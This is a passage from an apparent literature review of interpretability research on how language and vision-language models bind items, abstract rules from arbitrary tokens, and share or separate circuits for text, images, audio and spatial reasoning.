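In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The positional signal there was vague and often led to neighbouring items, so the other two mechanisms became more important. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. A simple mathematical model that combined the three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

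Binding is therefore not a single operation. Two reasoning tasks could both require it but depend on different mechanisms because one has a longer list or a question posed in the other direction. The model's design may matter too. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies how the method of encoding word order affects the mixture of mechanisms, using the ratio of positional to other retrieval. Ordinary text also gives each person several properties, such as a job, a home and a friend. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a grid-like code for this, with a separate cell for each combination of entity and relation.

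### Finding a rule in meaningless tokens

Binding keeps items together, but reasoning often requires applying a rule to new items. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this with sequences of arbitrary tokens:

iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe …

The first two lines follow the rule ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". Other problems used the rule ABB. The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on associations between them. An ordinary induction head can't help either, because "ks" and "ixe" have not appeared before. With two complete examples, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 95% of the time.

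Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves these problems in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third item of each example attend to the earlier item that matches it. They pass on that item's place in the example but not which token it is. Both "iac" and "ptest" are therefore represented as the variable A.
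2. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third items of the two examples and predict that the next variable will also be A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads use A as a pointer. They attend to the token that has the role of A in the unfinished line, and retrieve "ks".

To separate variables from tokens, the researchers patched activations into the prompt above from two different prompts.

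| What the patch tests | Source of the activations | Answer in the source prompt | Expected answer after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks … | ks | ixe |
| Tokens | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks … | ixe | ixe |

In the test for variables, the answer to both prompts is "ks", but "ks" is A in one prompt and B in the other. Copying a head that represents the token "ks" would change nothing, but copying a head that represents "the next item is B" would make the model answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. In the test for tokens, both prompts follow ABA, so only copying a head that represents the token would change the answer.

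The results matched the three stages. Patching for variables had an effect at the third item of each example in early layers, and at the end of the prompt in intermediate layers. Patching for tokens had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. The heads also mostly attended to the positions the hypothesis predicted.

The researchers then removed the heads of each type, starting with the most important, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same result. These heads are therefore necessary for the task, and patching them changes the model's answer in a predictable way.

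The variables aren't perfectly abstract. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads were more similar for tokens with the same role, but also retained some information about the specific token. However, a probe trained to tell the two rules apart was over 98% accurate on tokens it had never seen, so part of the representation doesn't depend on which tokens are used.

### The same stages in mostly different heads

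Yang and colleagues repeated the ABA and ABB experiment in 12 more models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three types of head. The GPT-2 models did worse and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

They also tested Llama 3.1 70B on two other tasks. In letter-string analogies, the model was given an example, such as [i j k] becoming [i j l], and had to change [w x y] in the same way. In verbal analogies, it had to give a synonym or an antonym, depending on the examples. The same three stages appeared in the same order. For the letter strings, MLPs seemed to perform an extra step after retrieval, turning the retrieved letter into the next or previous one.

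However, the heads that mattered for one task were often unimportant for another. The table shows how strongly the heads' scores correlated between tasks.

| Type of head | ABA/ABB and letter strings | Letter strings and verbal analogies | ABA/ABB and verbal analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Retrieval | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

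Noisy scores don't explain the result for retrieval heads, although they could lower these correlations. Those heads' scores were fairly consistent within each task, correlating at 0.94 between the two letter-string rules and at 0.46 between synonyms and antonyms. Even within verbal analogies, the correlation for symbolic induction heads was −0.63, so heads important for synonyms tended to be unimportant for antonyms, or to work against them. If the three-stage account is right, these tasks share an algorithm but use largely different components for it, with symbolic induction heads the most widely shared.

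### Symbolic induction and function vectors

Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Across all the heads in Llama 3.1 70B, scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.11. Symbolic induction heads are much more closely related to function vectors, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word.

Researchers find the heads that produce a function vector by shuffling the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and then replacing one head's output with its average over intact prompts. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer. This score had a correlation of 0.86 with the score for symbolic induction heads, so Yang and colleagues consider the two kinds of heads essentially the same. When they calculated the function-vector score at the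 third item of each example instead, it had a correlation of 0.47 with the score for symbol abstraction heads. They suggest that the model first works out the rule for each example separately and then combines the results.

The combined rule depends so little on the tokens that it can be moved between prompts. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and found that patches from the induction stage transferred between prompts with no tokens in common. Patching activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. In another version of the work, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, inserting a function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples to as much as 86% and largely replaced the induction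 stage.

This makes function vectors a good candidate for something many tasks share, but also less specific to reasoning. A model can use the same heads to infer from examples that it should give synonyms, which involves little reasoning in the usual sense. Even when tasks share heads, their vectors must differ, because the vector determines which task the model performs.

### Tags for objects in a picture

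A VLM faces a similar binding problem when it sees a red square and a blue circle. It must distinguish them from a blue square and a red circle, which have the same colours and shapes. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studies how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. The model was shown an image of several objects and a caption that described all but one, and it had to describe the remaining object.

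At the end of the caption, information about the missing object's location appeared before information about its colour and shape. The researchers patched attention heads between prompts to find which were responsible. When the activations came from an image with two objects swapped, heads mainly in layers 18 to 21 made the model repeat the object the caption had already described. These position ID heads compute the location of the object to describe next. When the activations came from an image where the missing object had the same location but a different colour, heads mainly in layers 21 to 27 made the model name the new colour. These feature retrieval heads attend to the image patches at the chosen location and retrieve the object's features.

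Another experiment changed the locations directly. An attention head finds a patch by its key, so the researchers calculated the average difference between keys at two locations. They added this difference to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other, much as Feng and Steinhardt had exchanged the tags on two countries. When they asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the colour of the other in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. This worked well only in layers 21 to 28, which contain the feature retrieval heads.

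The position IDs also help explain why VLMs confuse objects. Models make more mistakes when objects share colours and shapes, and the location information was weaker in such images. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the end of the caption with its average over easier images where the missing object was in the same place.

| Objects in the image | Accuracy when objects have distinct features | Accuracy when objects share features | Accuracy after the replacement |
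|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement gave the model the correct location and recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This shows that poor location information causes many of the errors, but not why the information was poor. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the work, traces the problem to an earlier stage, where ID retrieval heads (layers 12 to 16 in Qwen2-VL) use the caption's description of an object to find its location. This is presumably harder when several objects fit part of the description. The expanded study found evidence for the same sequence of stages in seven VLMs.

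### Why such mechanisms develop

Such mechanisms could appear in different tasks and models because the transformer's design favours them. Attention compares items and retrieves information from those that match, which is useful for working with variables. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems with one example each.

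They measured how far a network relied on variables by calculating the average difference between its activations for the two rules and adding this difference to the activations for a new problem. The flip rate is the share of answers that change to what the other rule would give. It depended strongly on how varied the training data was:

- With 200 different training problems, the flip rate was close to 0%. From 100,000 problems, it was 100%.
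- With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, it was 0%, and with 500 or more, it was close to 100%.
- When every token could take either role, it was 98%. When each token appeared only as A or only as B, so that the network could memorise its role, it fell to nearly 0%.
- With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for those trained on ten. The ten rules were also longer, though, so this comparison did not vary the number of rules alone.

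Networks that could memorise roles still solved new problems of the familiar kind, but those with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Some networks trained on data with little variety first found a solution that did not use variables, and developed variables only after much more training.

The network's design mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher when Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, such as separate queries, keys and values. Even a network made only of MLP layers, with no attention, reached 100%. They found similar effects of data variety in a binding task, where a network without attention also reached 100%.

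This weakens one argument for shared mechanisms. If varied data leads even very different networks to represent variables, a single model could develop similar mechanisms for two tasks independently. Finding variables or tags in both tasks would then be evidence that both required a general solution, but not that the model uses the same heads for both.

The small transformers also did not reproduce the full three-stage mechanism. They developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They stored the two tokens of the unfinished line in separate parts of the residual stream and rotated these parts when the rule required it, so that the correct token was where the output stage would read it. Models can therefore solve the same simple task with different algorithms after the first stage. Li and Webb suggest that a greater variety of rules might produce the missing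 heads, but they haven't tested this.

### Do pictures, deduction and arithmetic use the same operations?

The mechanisms for text and images have a similar form. In both, the model attaches a tag to each item by something close to vector addition, then selects a tag and uses it to retrieve the item's content. The tags differ, mostly following the order of items in a text and the location of objects in an image. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports a three-stage mechanism within a vision network as well, so this kind of processing can occur outside the language model.

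None of these studies shows that a model uses the same heads for both text and images. Assouel and colleagues describe the visual mechanism as "a different circuit altogether" from the one that Yang and colleagues found, partly because its purpose is to separate the objects in a scene rather than to find a rule. A fairer comparison would be to give one VLM the same binding problem as a sentence and as a picture, and score every head on both.

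Training on images can still change how a model binds items in text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on questions that required two lookups. Given "red circle and green triangle" and a list that assigned an item to each shape, it had to name the item assigned to the red shape. After training on text with up to eight shapes, the model relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism, and its accuracy averaged only 37.2% on longer texts. They then trained it on images of the shapes, where token order was a poor guide, followed by a mixture of images and text. After this, the model mostly matched items by their content, and its accuracy on the longer texts rose to 69.5%.

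Part of this gain probably came from exposure to longer inputs, since text-only training with meaningless tokens inserted between the pairs raised accuracy to 57.5%. But the shift in mechanism persisted after the model returned mainly to text, and Buzeta and colleagues found a similar shift between existing language models and the VLMs built on them. Learning from images must therefore change some of the mechanisms a model uses to bind text. The change could be in shared heads or in separate ones.

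There is even less direct evidence of reuse across types of reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested neither deduction nor arithmetic, and the binding experiments mostly tested lookups. Deduction and arithmetic plausibly both need binding. To calculate 226 − 68, a model must keep track of which number to subtract, and to apply a rule, it must not confuse the condition with the conclusion. But a model could use different heads for this, or avoid binding. For example, the GPT-2 model that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled steps added the numbers without working out which value belonged to which variable.

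Different reasoning types could still share binding heads, because Han and colleagues counted only MLP neurons when comparing them. Hanna and colleagues found above-average overlap among three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects, as we would expect if those tasks shared some binding mechanisms. However, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that mostly different heads linked objects to boxes when the same contents were described in two ways. If rewording can change which heads a model uses, the fact that deduction and arithmetic both need binding is weak evidence that they use the same heads.

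Even proof that many kinds of reasoning reuse binding and retrieval would tell us little about reasoning, because models also use these operations for tasks that involve little reasoning. Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model needs binding whenever it deals with two or more objects of the same kind. It needs to bind names to cities to repeat an address from a list, and it needs retrieval to copy a word. If deduction and arithmetic shared only these operations, they would share only what reading a table also requires.

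This objection applies less to the symbol abstraction heads. They detect that two items stand in the same relation whatever the items are, which is closer to reasoning than looking up an address is. But verbal analogies, which on the surface least resemble the other two tasks, shared hardly any of these heads with them.

Binding can still matter for reasoning without being specific to it. In the experiments with images, correcting the location information removed about half of the extra errors, although the model's ability to recognise colours and shapes had not changed. A model that fails at a deduction might likewise be applying the rule correctly to the wrong object. To distinguish binding errors from deduction errors, researchers could test a model on facts stated in the prompt and on conclusions that follow from them, before and after disabling the binding heads. If accuracy fell equally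 on both, the damage would probably be to the lookup of facts. A larger drop on the conclusions would be harder to interpret, since deductions may require more lookups, so the questions about stated facts would need to require just as many.

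## Does a model treat a picture and a text of the same problem alike?

Nikankin and colleagues gave three VLMs (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) the same problems as text and as images, and compared the components each model used for the two versions. Studies of binding have found similar mechanisms for words and pictures, but they did not make this comparison. The problems came from five tasks, and the text or image was followed by nearly the same question. The table describes the tasks and gives Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy.

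| Task | Text version | Image version | Accuracy on text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" | A picture of the objects | 79% | 71% |
| Arithmetic | A calculation such as "10*48" | The calculation printed on a white background | 99% | 68% |
| Spatial order | The colours of four objects in a row | A scene with four coloured objects | 87% | 74% |
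| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph | 74% | 68% |
| Sentiment | A description of a happy, sad or neutral scene | A picture of the scene | 97% | 93% |

The other two models were also usually more accurate on text, although Pixtral did better on images in counting and spatial order.

These tasks require less reasoning than you would expect from their names. Factual recall and sentiment require little. The image version of the arithmetic task mainly adds reading printed digits, and the text version of the spatial task only requires finding the item at a certain place in a list.

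### Different components, interchangeable parts

The text and image circuits for the same task shared only 18% of their components on average, after correction for chance. The table shows the overlap for each part of the circuits and the result of swapping that part for its counterpart in the other modality.

| Position in the prompt | Components shared | Result of swapping this part |
|---|---|---|
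| The data (the text or the image) | Almost none | Faithfulness falls to about the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Faithfulness changes little |
| The last token, where the model gives its answer | 38% | Faithfulness changes little |

The components that process a list of words are therefore about as useful for processing a picture as random ones. After this input stage, the text and picture circuits can substitute for each other even though they share few components. This is probably because the model has redundant components and the form of the input affects which of them contribute most.

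Image circuits were also usually larger than text circuits, which by itself lowers the measured overlap.

Adding images late in training does not seem to fully explain the separation. Qwen2-VL's language model began as text-only, while Gemma-3's was trained on images throughout pre-training, and both had largely separate circuits for images and text.

It is harder to tell whether the interchangeable parts do any reasoning. In Llama 3 8B, the late MLPs at the last token both compute the sum and make the right answer more likely. If these VLMs add in the same way, the part at the last token includes the addition, and the swap is evidence that both modalities share it. However, the researchers compared each swap only with random components, not with the corresponding part of another task's circuit. If the last part of the counting circuit could also replace the last part of the arithmetic circuit,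 that would show that both can output numbers, but not necessarily that they do the same calculation.

### Pictures resemble text too late

Since the circuits differ mainly in how they process the data, Nikankin and colleagues compared the activations for each image with those for its text version. The two became more similar in later layers, but by then the model had already moved much of the image information to later token positions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that visual information moves from the image tokens to the text tokens in intermediate layers, after which patching the image tokens no longer affects the answer.

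If image activations from later layers are easier for the rest of the model to use, providing them earlier should help. Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied these activations back into earlier layers, a technique called back-patching that Biran and colleagues had used on models that identified a bridge entity too late. Back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for sentiment in Pixtral. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

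Back-patching also gives the model more computation, because the activations pass through some layers twice. To test whether this explained the gains, the researchers also back-patched the text prompts, which helped less than back-patching the image prompts in about 79% of cases. This only partly rules out the explanation, because the models were usually more accurate on text and had less room to improve. In arithmetic, for instance, Qwen2-VL already solved 99% of the text problems. But repeating the back-patching usually lowered accuracy, so more computation does not help in general.

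### Neurons shared by a language model and a VLM

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, report a much higher overlap. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM. The language model solved word problems, and the VLM solved geometry problems with diagrams. Of the 6,312 neurons important in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) were important in both.

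In this study, a neuron is a row or column of a weight matrix in either the attention or MLP part of a layer. It counts as important if setting it to zero changes the layer's output by more than a fixed amount on every test problem. Most of the shared neurons are in the matrices that compute attention keys. The researchers do not report the overlap expected by chance, which would be higher for neurons concentrated in one type of matrix than for neurons spread across the whole model.

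Cui and colleagues match neurons between two models by location, so neuron 12,953 in layer 14 of one model corresponds to the neuron in the same place in the other. This works because both models have the same language backbone, Qwen2.5. They inherited the same neurons, and later training on mathematics or images modified those neurons without rearranging them. Matching by location would make little sense for unrelated models, because training can put the same function anywhere in a layer.

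Much of the overlap could therefore have existed before either model was specialised. Three other pairs with a common backbone had overlaps of 68–72%. A fifth pair, LLaVA-Next-8B and DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B, had 48%. Cui and colleagues describe this pair as having different backbones and take the overlap as a sign of universal reasoning neurons, but their list of models gives Llama 3 as the backbone of both. Measuring the overlap on text and images that require no reasoning would help separate these explanations. If it were also about 75%, the original figure would reflect the models' shared backbone and be weak evidence about reasoning.

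Cui and colleagues also removed the shared neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 48.8% to zero. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers and types of matrix lowered it only to 36.4%. They conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for reasoning and specific to it.

The shared neurons are clearly necessary, but it isn't clear that they are specific to solving problems. Removing them also reduced the score to zero on all the other tests, including POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains. A model that guessed would get about half of those questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. Random neurons are a weak control because most of them have little effect on anything. A better control would be to remove neurons that have an equally large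 effect on ordinary text, then check whether the model could still write fluently but no longer solve problems.

As further evidence, the researchers amplified individual neurons and recorded which tokens the model produced most often. They used GPT-4o to classify these tokens and linked about 80% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to mathematics. But the prompts were mathematics problems, so mathematical tokens would probably be common whichever neuron they amplified.

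They then used the shared neurons to transfer ability from the language model to the VLM. They took the difference between the two models' weights, kept its main components, and added a fraction of the result to the VLM, changing only the shared neurons. MathVista accuracy rose by 4.7 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4.6 points in the 7B version, but by less than a point in two other models, and it fell slightly in a fifth. Perception scores changed little. The method can work, but the researchers do not report what happens when they update the same number of neurons outside the shared set, so the gains do not show that choosing the shared neurons matters.

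### Why 18% and 74.5% are compatible

The two studies measure different things.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | One VLM with itself | A language model and a VLM with the same backbone |
| Problems | The same problem as text and as an image | Word problems, and geometry problems with diagrams |
| Text in the image prompts | A short question | The problem and the model's own written solution |
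| Components | Attention heads and MLP neurons, counted separately at each position | Rows and columns of weight matrices, regardless of position |
| A component is important if | It changes the model's preference between two answers | It changes the output of its own layer |

The last difference probably has the largest effect. A neuron that helps the model process any sentence responds similarly to "56 + 14" and to a contrasting sum, so Nikankin and colleagues would give it almost no score, but Cui and colleagues would count it as important in both models. Because of the written solutions, the VLM also processes a lot of text in both kinds of problem.

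Both figures could therefore be true of the same VLM. It could keep most of the neurons it inherited from a language model but use different ones to distinguish between answers when the problem is a picture. The 18% figure is more relevant to whether a model treats the two forms alike, because it comes from matched problems in a single model.

### A common space for words and pictures

Different components can still exchange information in a common format. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models convert all kinds of input into a shared space in their middle layers, process it there, and convert the result into the required form in their late layers. The name comes from a theory that the human brain has a hub that combines information from different senses.

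In two vision-language models, the activations for a photograph were more similar to those for its own caption than to those for other captions. The logit lens applies a model's final matrix to activations in earlier layers to find which words they most resemble. When it was used on LLaVA-7B's activations for a plain red, green, blue or black image, the closest word in the model's whole vocabulary was the name of the colour up to about 20% of the time.

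Interventions provide better evidence that models use this shared space. Researchers showed Chameleon-7B an image with two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with a vector derived from the word for a third colour. This could make the model report the third colour instead. In a text experiment, they gave Llama models sums such as "4 = 1 + 3". At the plus sign, they added the vector for the word "two" and subtracted the one for "three". The models then wrote "4 = 1 + 2 + 1", with success rates reaching 90% or more. They used a number word's vector in a calculation with digits and adjusted the rest of the sum to fit.

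A model can also use the same representation of a task for text and images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave VLMs written examples such as "Greece : Athens" and copied the activation at the last separator before the answer. This activation, called a task vector, is closely related to the function vectors that some attention heads produce. The researchers then inserted the task vector while the model processed an image of a different country, with no other indication of the task. Across six tasks of this kind, Idefics2 answered correctly 51% of the time, compared with 18% when the same written examples were in the prompt and 43% with image examples.

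Task vectors from text and image examples clustered by task, although the activations for the examples themselves remained separated by modality. Vectors from the language model on which Idefics2 is based worked just as well in the VLM, with an accuracy of 52%. The model had therefore learned to represent these tasks before it processed any images, which is another effect of building the VLM from an existing language model. But Luo and colleagues also found cross-modal transfer in Mantis-Fuyu, which its developers trained on text and images together from the start. These results show that text and images can share a task representation, but all six tasks were simple associations, such as a food and its colour, so they don't show that the two modalities share the steps of more complex reasoning.

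The poor result with written examples in the prompt also shows that a model can have a shared representation and fail to use it. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) found a similar failure in the opposite direction, using a shape-counting task that is much easier with an image than with a text description. On the text version, the language models inside Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did about as badly as language models without visual training. Learning to use pictures had not taught them to form something like a picture from a description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B became more accurate on the text version after the researchers trained it to reproduce, from the text, the activations that the image would produce.

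### Moving reasoning between models

If a VLM uses the same weights to reason about text and pictures, improving those weights with text alone should help with pictures too. Researchers can test this by merging models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, combined a VLM with a language model trained on mathematics:

θ′ = θ_base + λ(θ_VLM − θ_base) + (1 − λ)(θ_reason − θ_base)

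Here θ_base is the weights of the language model from which the VLM and the mathematics model were both trained, θ_VLM is the weights of the VLM's language part, θ_reason is the weights of the mathematics model, and θ′ is the weights of the merged model. The researchers mostly set λ to 0.9, so the merged model kept 90% of what the VLM had learned and gained 10% of what the mathematics model had learned. They left the image encoder unchanged. The two models must share a base model, because averaging the weights of unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense.

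One such merger raised LLaVA-Next-8B's accuracy on the MathVerse test from 25.9% to 32.0% when most of the information was in the text. When the whole question was in the image, accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 17.4%. Merging also slightly lowered scores on some heavily visual tasks. This fits the finding that text and image circuits differ most in how they process the data, because better mathematical reasoning cannot correct errors in extracting information from the diagram.

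Chen and colleagues disabled parts of the model and found that perception depended mainly on early layers and mathematical reasoning on middle and late ones. Even so, *FRISM* (2026) reports that existing merging methods usually improve visual reasoning but weaken perception, or the reverse.

A merger also transfers differences between the models that have nothing to do with reasoning. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, addressed this by separating the difference into two parts:

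R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

V is the language part of the VLM, B is a language model before reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), and R is the same language model afterwards. Only R − B contains what the model learned from reinforcement learning on written mathematics. For each weight matrix, the researchers kept only the strongest direction of this change and scaled it up to the size of the full change.

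They then added 5% of this scaled change, together with 5% of B − V, to the weights of Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy on MathVision, another test of mathematics with images, rose from 37.5% to 49.0%, compared with 40.5% for an ordinary merger. On MathVista, it rose from 75% to 81%, while random changes of the same size left it at about 74%, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. MathVision accuracy rose less in two older VLMs, from 13.8% to 18.1% in one and from 17.1% to 17.4% in the other.

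This is good evidence that training on text can improve weights that a VLM uses on visual problems. But a VLM often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and once it has described the diagram in words, the rest of the problem is text. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, merged models wrote much longer answers to geometry and algebra questions, and accuracy improved most on the tasks where answers grew most. The improved weights may therefore mostly process the model's own writing. Repeating the experiments with one-word answers would help show whether the model also reasons better about the picture itself.

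### When the question comes before the picture

In Nikankin and colleagues' paired tasks, the data came before the question. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the question couldn't affect how the model processed the image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question first and examined how it changed the activations for the image.

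The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of a few coloured shapes with questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" From the middle layers on, a probe could detect whether the question was about a given object. It could not do so when the text before the image only described the objects. They then averaged the difference between an object's activations when it was relevant and when it was not. Adding this average difference to an irrelevant object's activations could make the model treat the object as relevant. For example, they could make the model include a blue cross when counting green shapes.

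This worked about 60% of the time for counting, and almost always for yes-or-no questions and questions about spatial relations. A vector from one task usually worked for the others too, although the spatial vector worked poorly for counting. Vectors from the simple pictures also worked on photographs. The model therefore seems to mark objects as relevant in a way that several visual tasks share.

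Asking about shapes also strengthened the model's representation of an object's shape more than its colour, and asking about colours did the opposite. In later layers, the shape and colour of the relevant object became more prominent. When Song and colleagues froze that object's activations so that later layers could not change them, the model became less confident in the right answer.

The near-zero overlap at the data positions might therefore depend partly on the order of the prompt. If the question came first, the model could do some of the work of answering it at the image tokens, and perhaps at the corresponding words in the text version. Nobody seems to have compared the two circuits with the question first. The source of the picture can also matter. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, models locating an object relied on the image tokens for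 synthetic pictures but mostly on the text tokens for natural ones.

### Models without an image encoder

Most VLMs receive their images from a separately trained encoder, which could be one reason they process pictures and text differently. Some newer models, such as Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, have no such encoder. They convert patches of pixels and short audio segments almost directly into tokens, so they could combine modalities from the first layer.

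*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that models do not treat pictures and text alike. The researchers processed the same image or recording with different accompanying inputs and compared the resulting activations, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In Gemma-4, the score stayed well above 0.9 for the first 12 of its 48 layers, then declined. In those first 12 layers, the model encoded each modality in almost the same way regardless of the others.

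The researchers also tested whether early mixing is useful on OmniBench, a set of 1,142 questions that require both an image and a recording. When they processed the text, image and sound separately for the first 12 layers and then combined them, both models did about as well as usual (40% for Gemma-4 and 44% for Inkling-Small, where guessing gives 25%). When they combined them later, Gemma-4 fell to the level of guessing and Inkling-Small to about 37%.

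These models therefore learn to encode modalities separately even when their design does not require it. This does not mean they use separate components, because the same early layers process every modality. Harwath and colleagues compared activations, not circuits, so the same neurons could help encode both images and sound.

### Audio and video

Research on audio has mostly examined how models recognise sounds. In SALMONN, a model for sound and text, Wu and colleagues found that the activations for a recording were more similar to those for its own label, such as "duck quacking", than to those for other labels. They also used English words to change whether the model identified a sound as coming from a mammal. In Gemma-4, Harwath and colleagues found that information about speech sounds peaked in layer 8 and information about words in layer 9, while information about the meaning of the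 whole sentence grew from layer 10 onwards.

These results suggest that speech takes a form similar to text before it reaches the later layers. They don't show whether a model adds two spoken numbers with the same components it uses for two written ones. Researchers could find out by adding a spoken version of each problem to the experiment with paired tasks.

There is even less evidence for video. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) examined how four VLMs match assembly diagrams to video of someone carrying out the steps. At the image encoder, activations for diagrams and video frames had almost no similarity, with scores between 0.001 and 0.101. Adding a text description cut the models' attention to the diagrams by about half and to the video by about a third. But the similarity scores were measured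 before the language model processed either input, so its layers could still use the same components for both.

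## Does reasoning about space draw on visual structure?

A model can receive the same layout as a photograph or as a sentence such as "The cup is left of the plate". If it learned about space partly from pictures, it might use that knowledge when it reads a description. Han and colleagues' 46 tasks included no questions about the relative positions of objects, but other researchers have studied such questions, first with pictures and then with text alone.

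### How a VLM records where things are

To answer "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", a VLM has to connect locations in the image with words in the question. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that it adds a vector for an object's location, which they call a spatial ID, to the activation of the word for that object. To estimate these vectors, they placed objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, asked questions such as "Is there a dog?", and calculated

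Δ(i, j) = average over objects o of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)]

Here φ(o, i, j) is the activation at the object's word when the object is in cell (i, j), and φ̄(o) is its average over all 16 cells. Subtracting φ̄(o) removes what the model represents about the object itself, and averaging over many objects leaves only what depends on location. The resulting vectors form a rough grid, and the model's activations for the words "left" and "right" lie closest to the matching sides.

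To find out when the model uses this information, the researchers ran it on a photograph and its mirror image, then swapped activations between the two runs. Swapping activations at the image patches changed the answer only in early layers, while swapping them at all the text tokens mattered more in later layers. Swapping them at only the object words had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, so location information seems to pass through those words on its way to the answer.

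Pushing the spatial IDs towards the opposite answer in 11 VLMs flipped a median of about 64% of answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. Spatial IDs therefore influence answers, but a large push in any direction flips quite a few.

The grid is flat, which may explain some errors about depth. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, IDs that differed only in height also changed whether the model described an object as in front or behind. Video models have a similar code for time. Adding the ID for a late frame to an object's word made LLaVA-Video more likely to say that the object appeared "after" something else.

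### Tracing spatial errors to their source

A wrong answer about a picture could come from the image encoder, the transfer of locations to words, or later reasoning. Kang and colleagues used spatial IDs to distinguish these possibilities in LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. When either model answered wrongly, its IDs tended to encode the wrong locations for the objects, so the later layers were probably reasoning correctly from wrong locations.

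The researchers then blurred parts of each image. When LLaVA answered wrongly, its answers depended less on the object in question and more on other parts of the image than when it answered correctly. This suggests that its encoder had failed to find the object. Llama showed no such difference, so its errors probably arose when location information moved from the image to the words. The researchers call these conclusions preliminary, and each model's errors may have more than one cause.

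Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that most of the location information comes from the vision encoder. They gave VLMs images of three objects in a row and trained a probe to read each object's position from the encoder's output. The probe also worked on the empty background above and below each object. Swapping only the patches that contained the left and right objects did not reliably change the model's answer, but swapping the background above and below them as well did.

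Removing the encoder's information about order lowered accuracy, but it stayed above chance. The language model computed its own order in the middle layers, this time at the objects' own patches, which gave it a weaker backup for the encoder.

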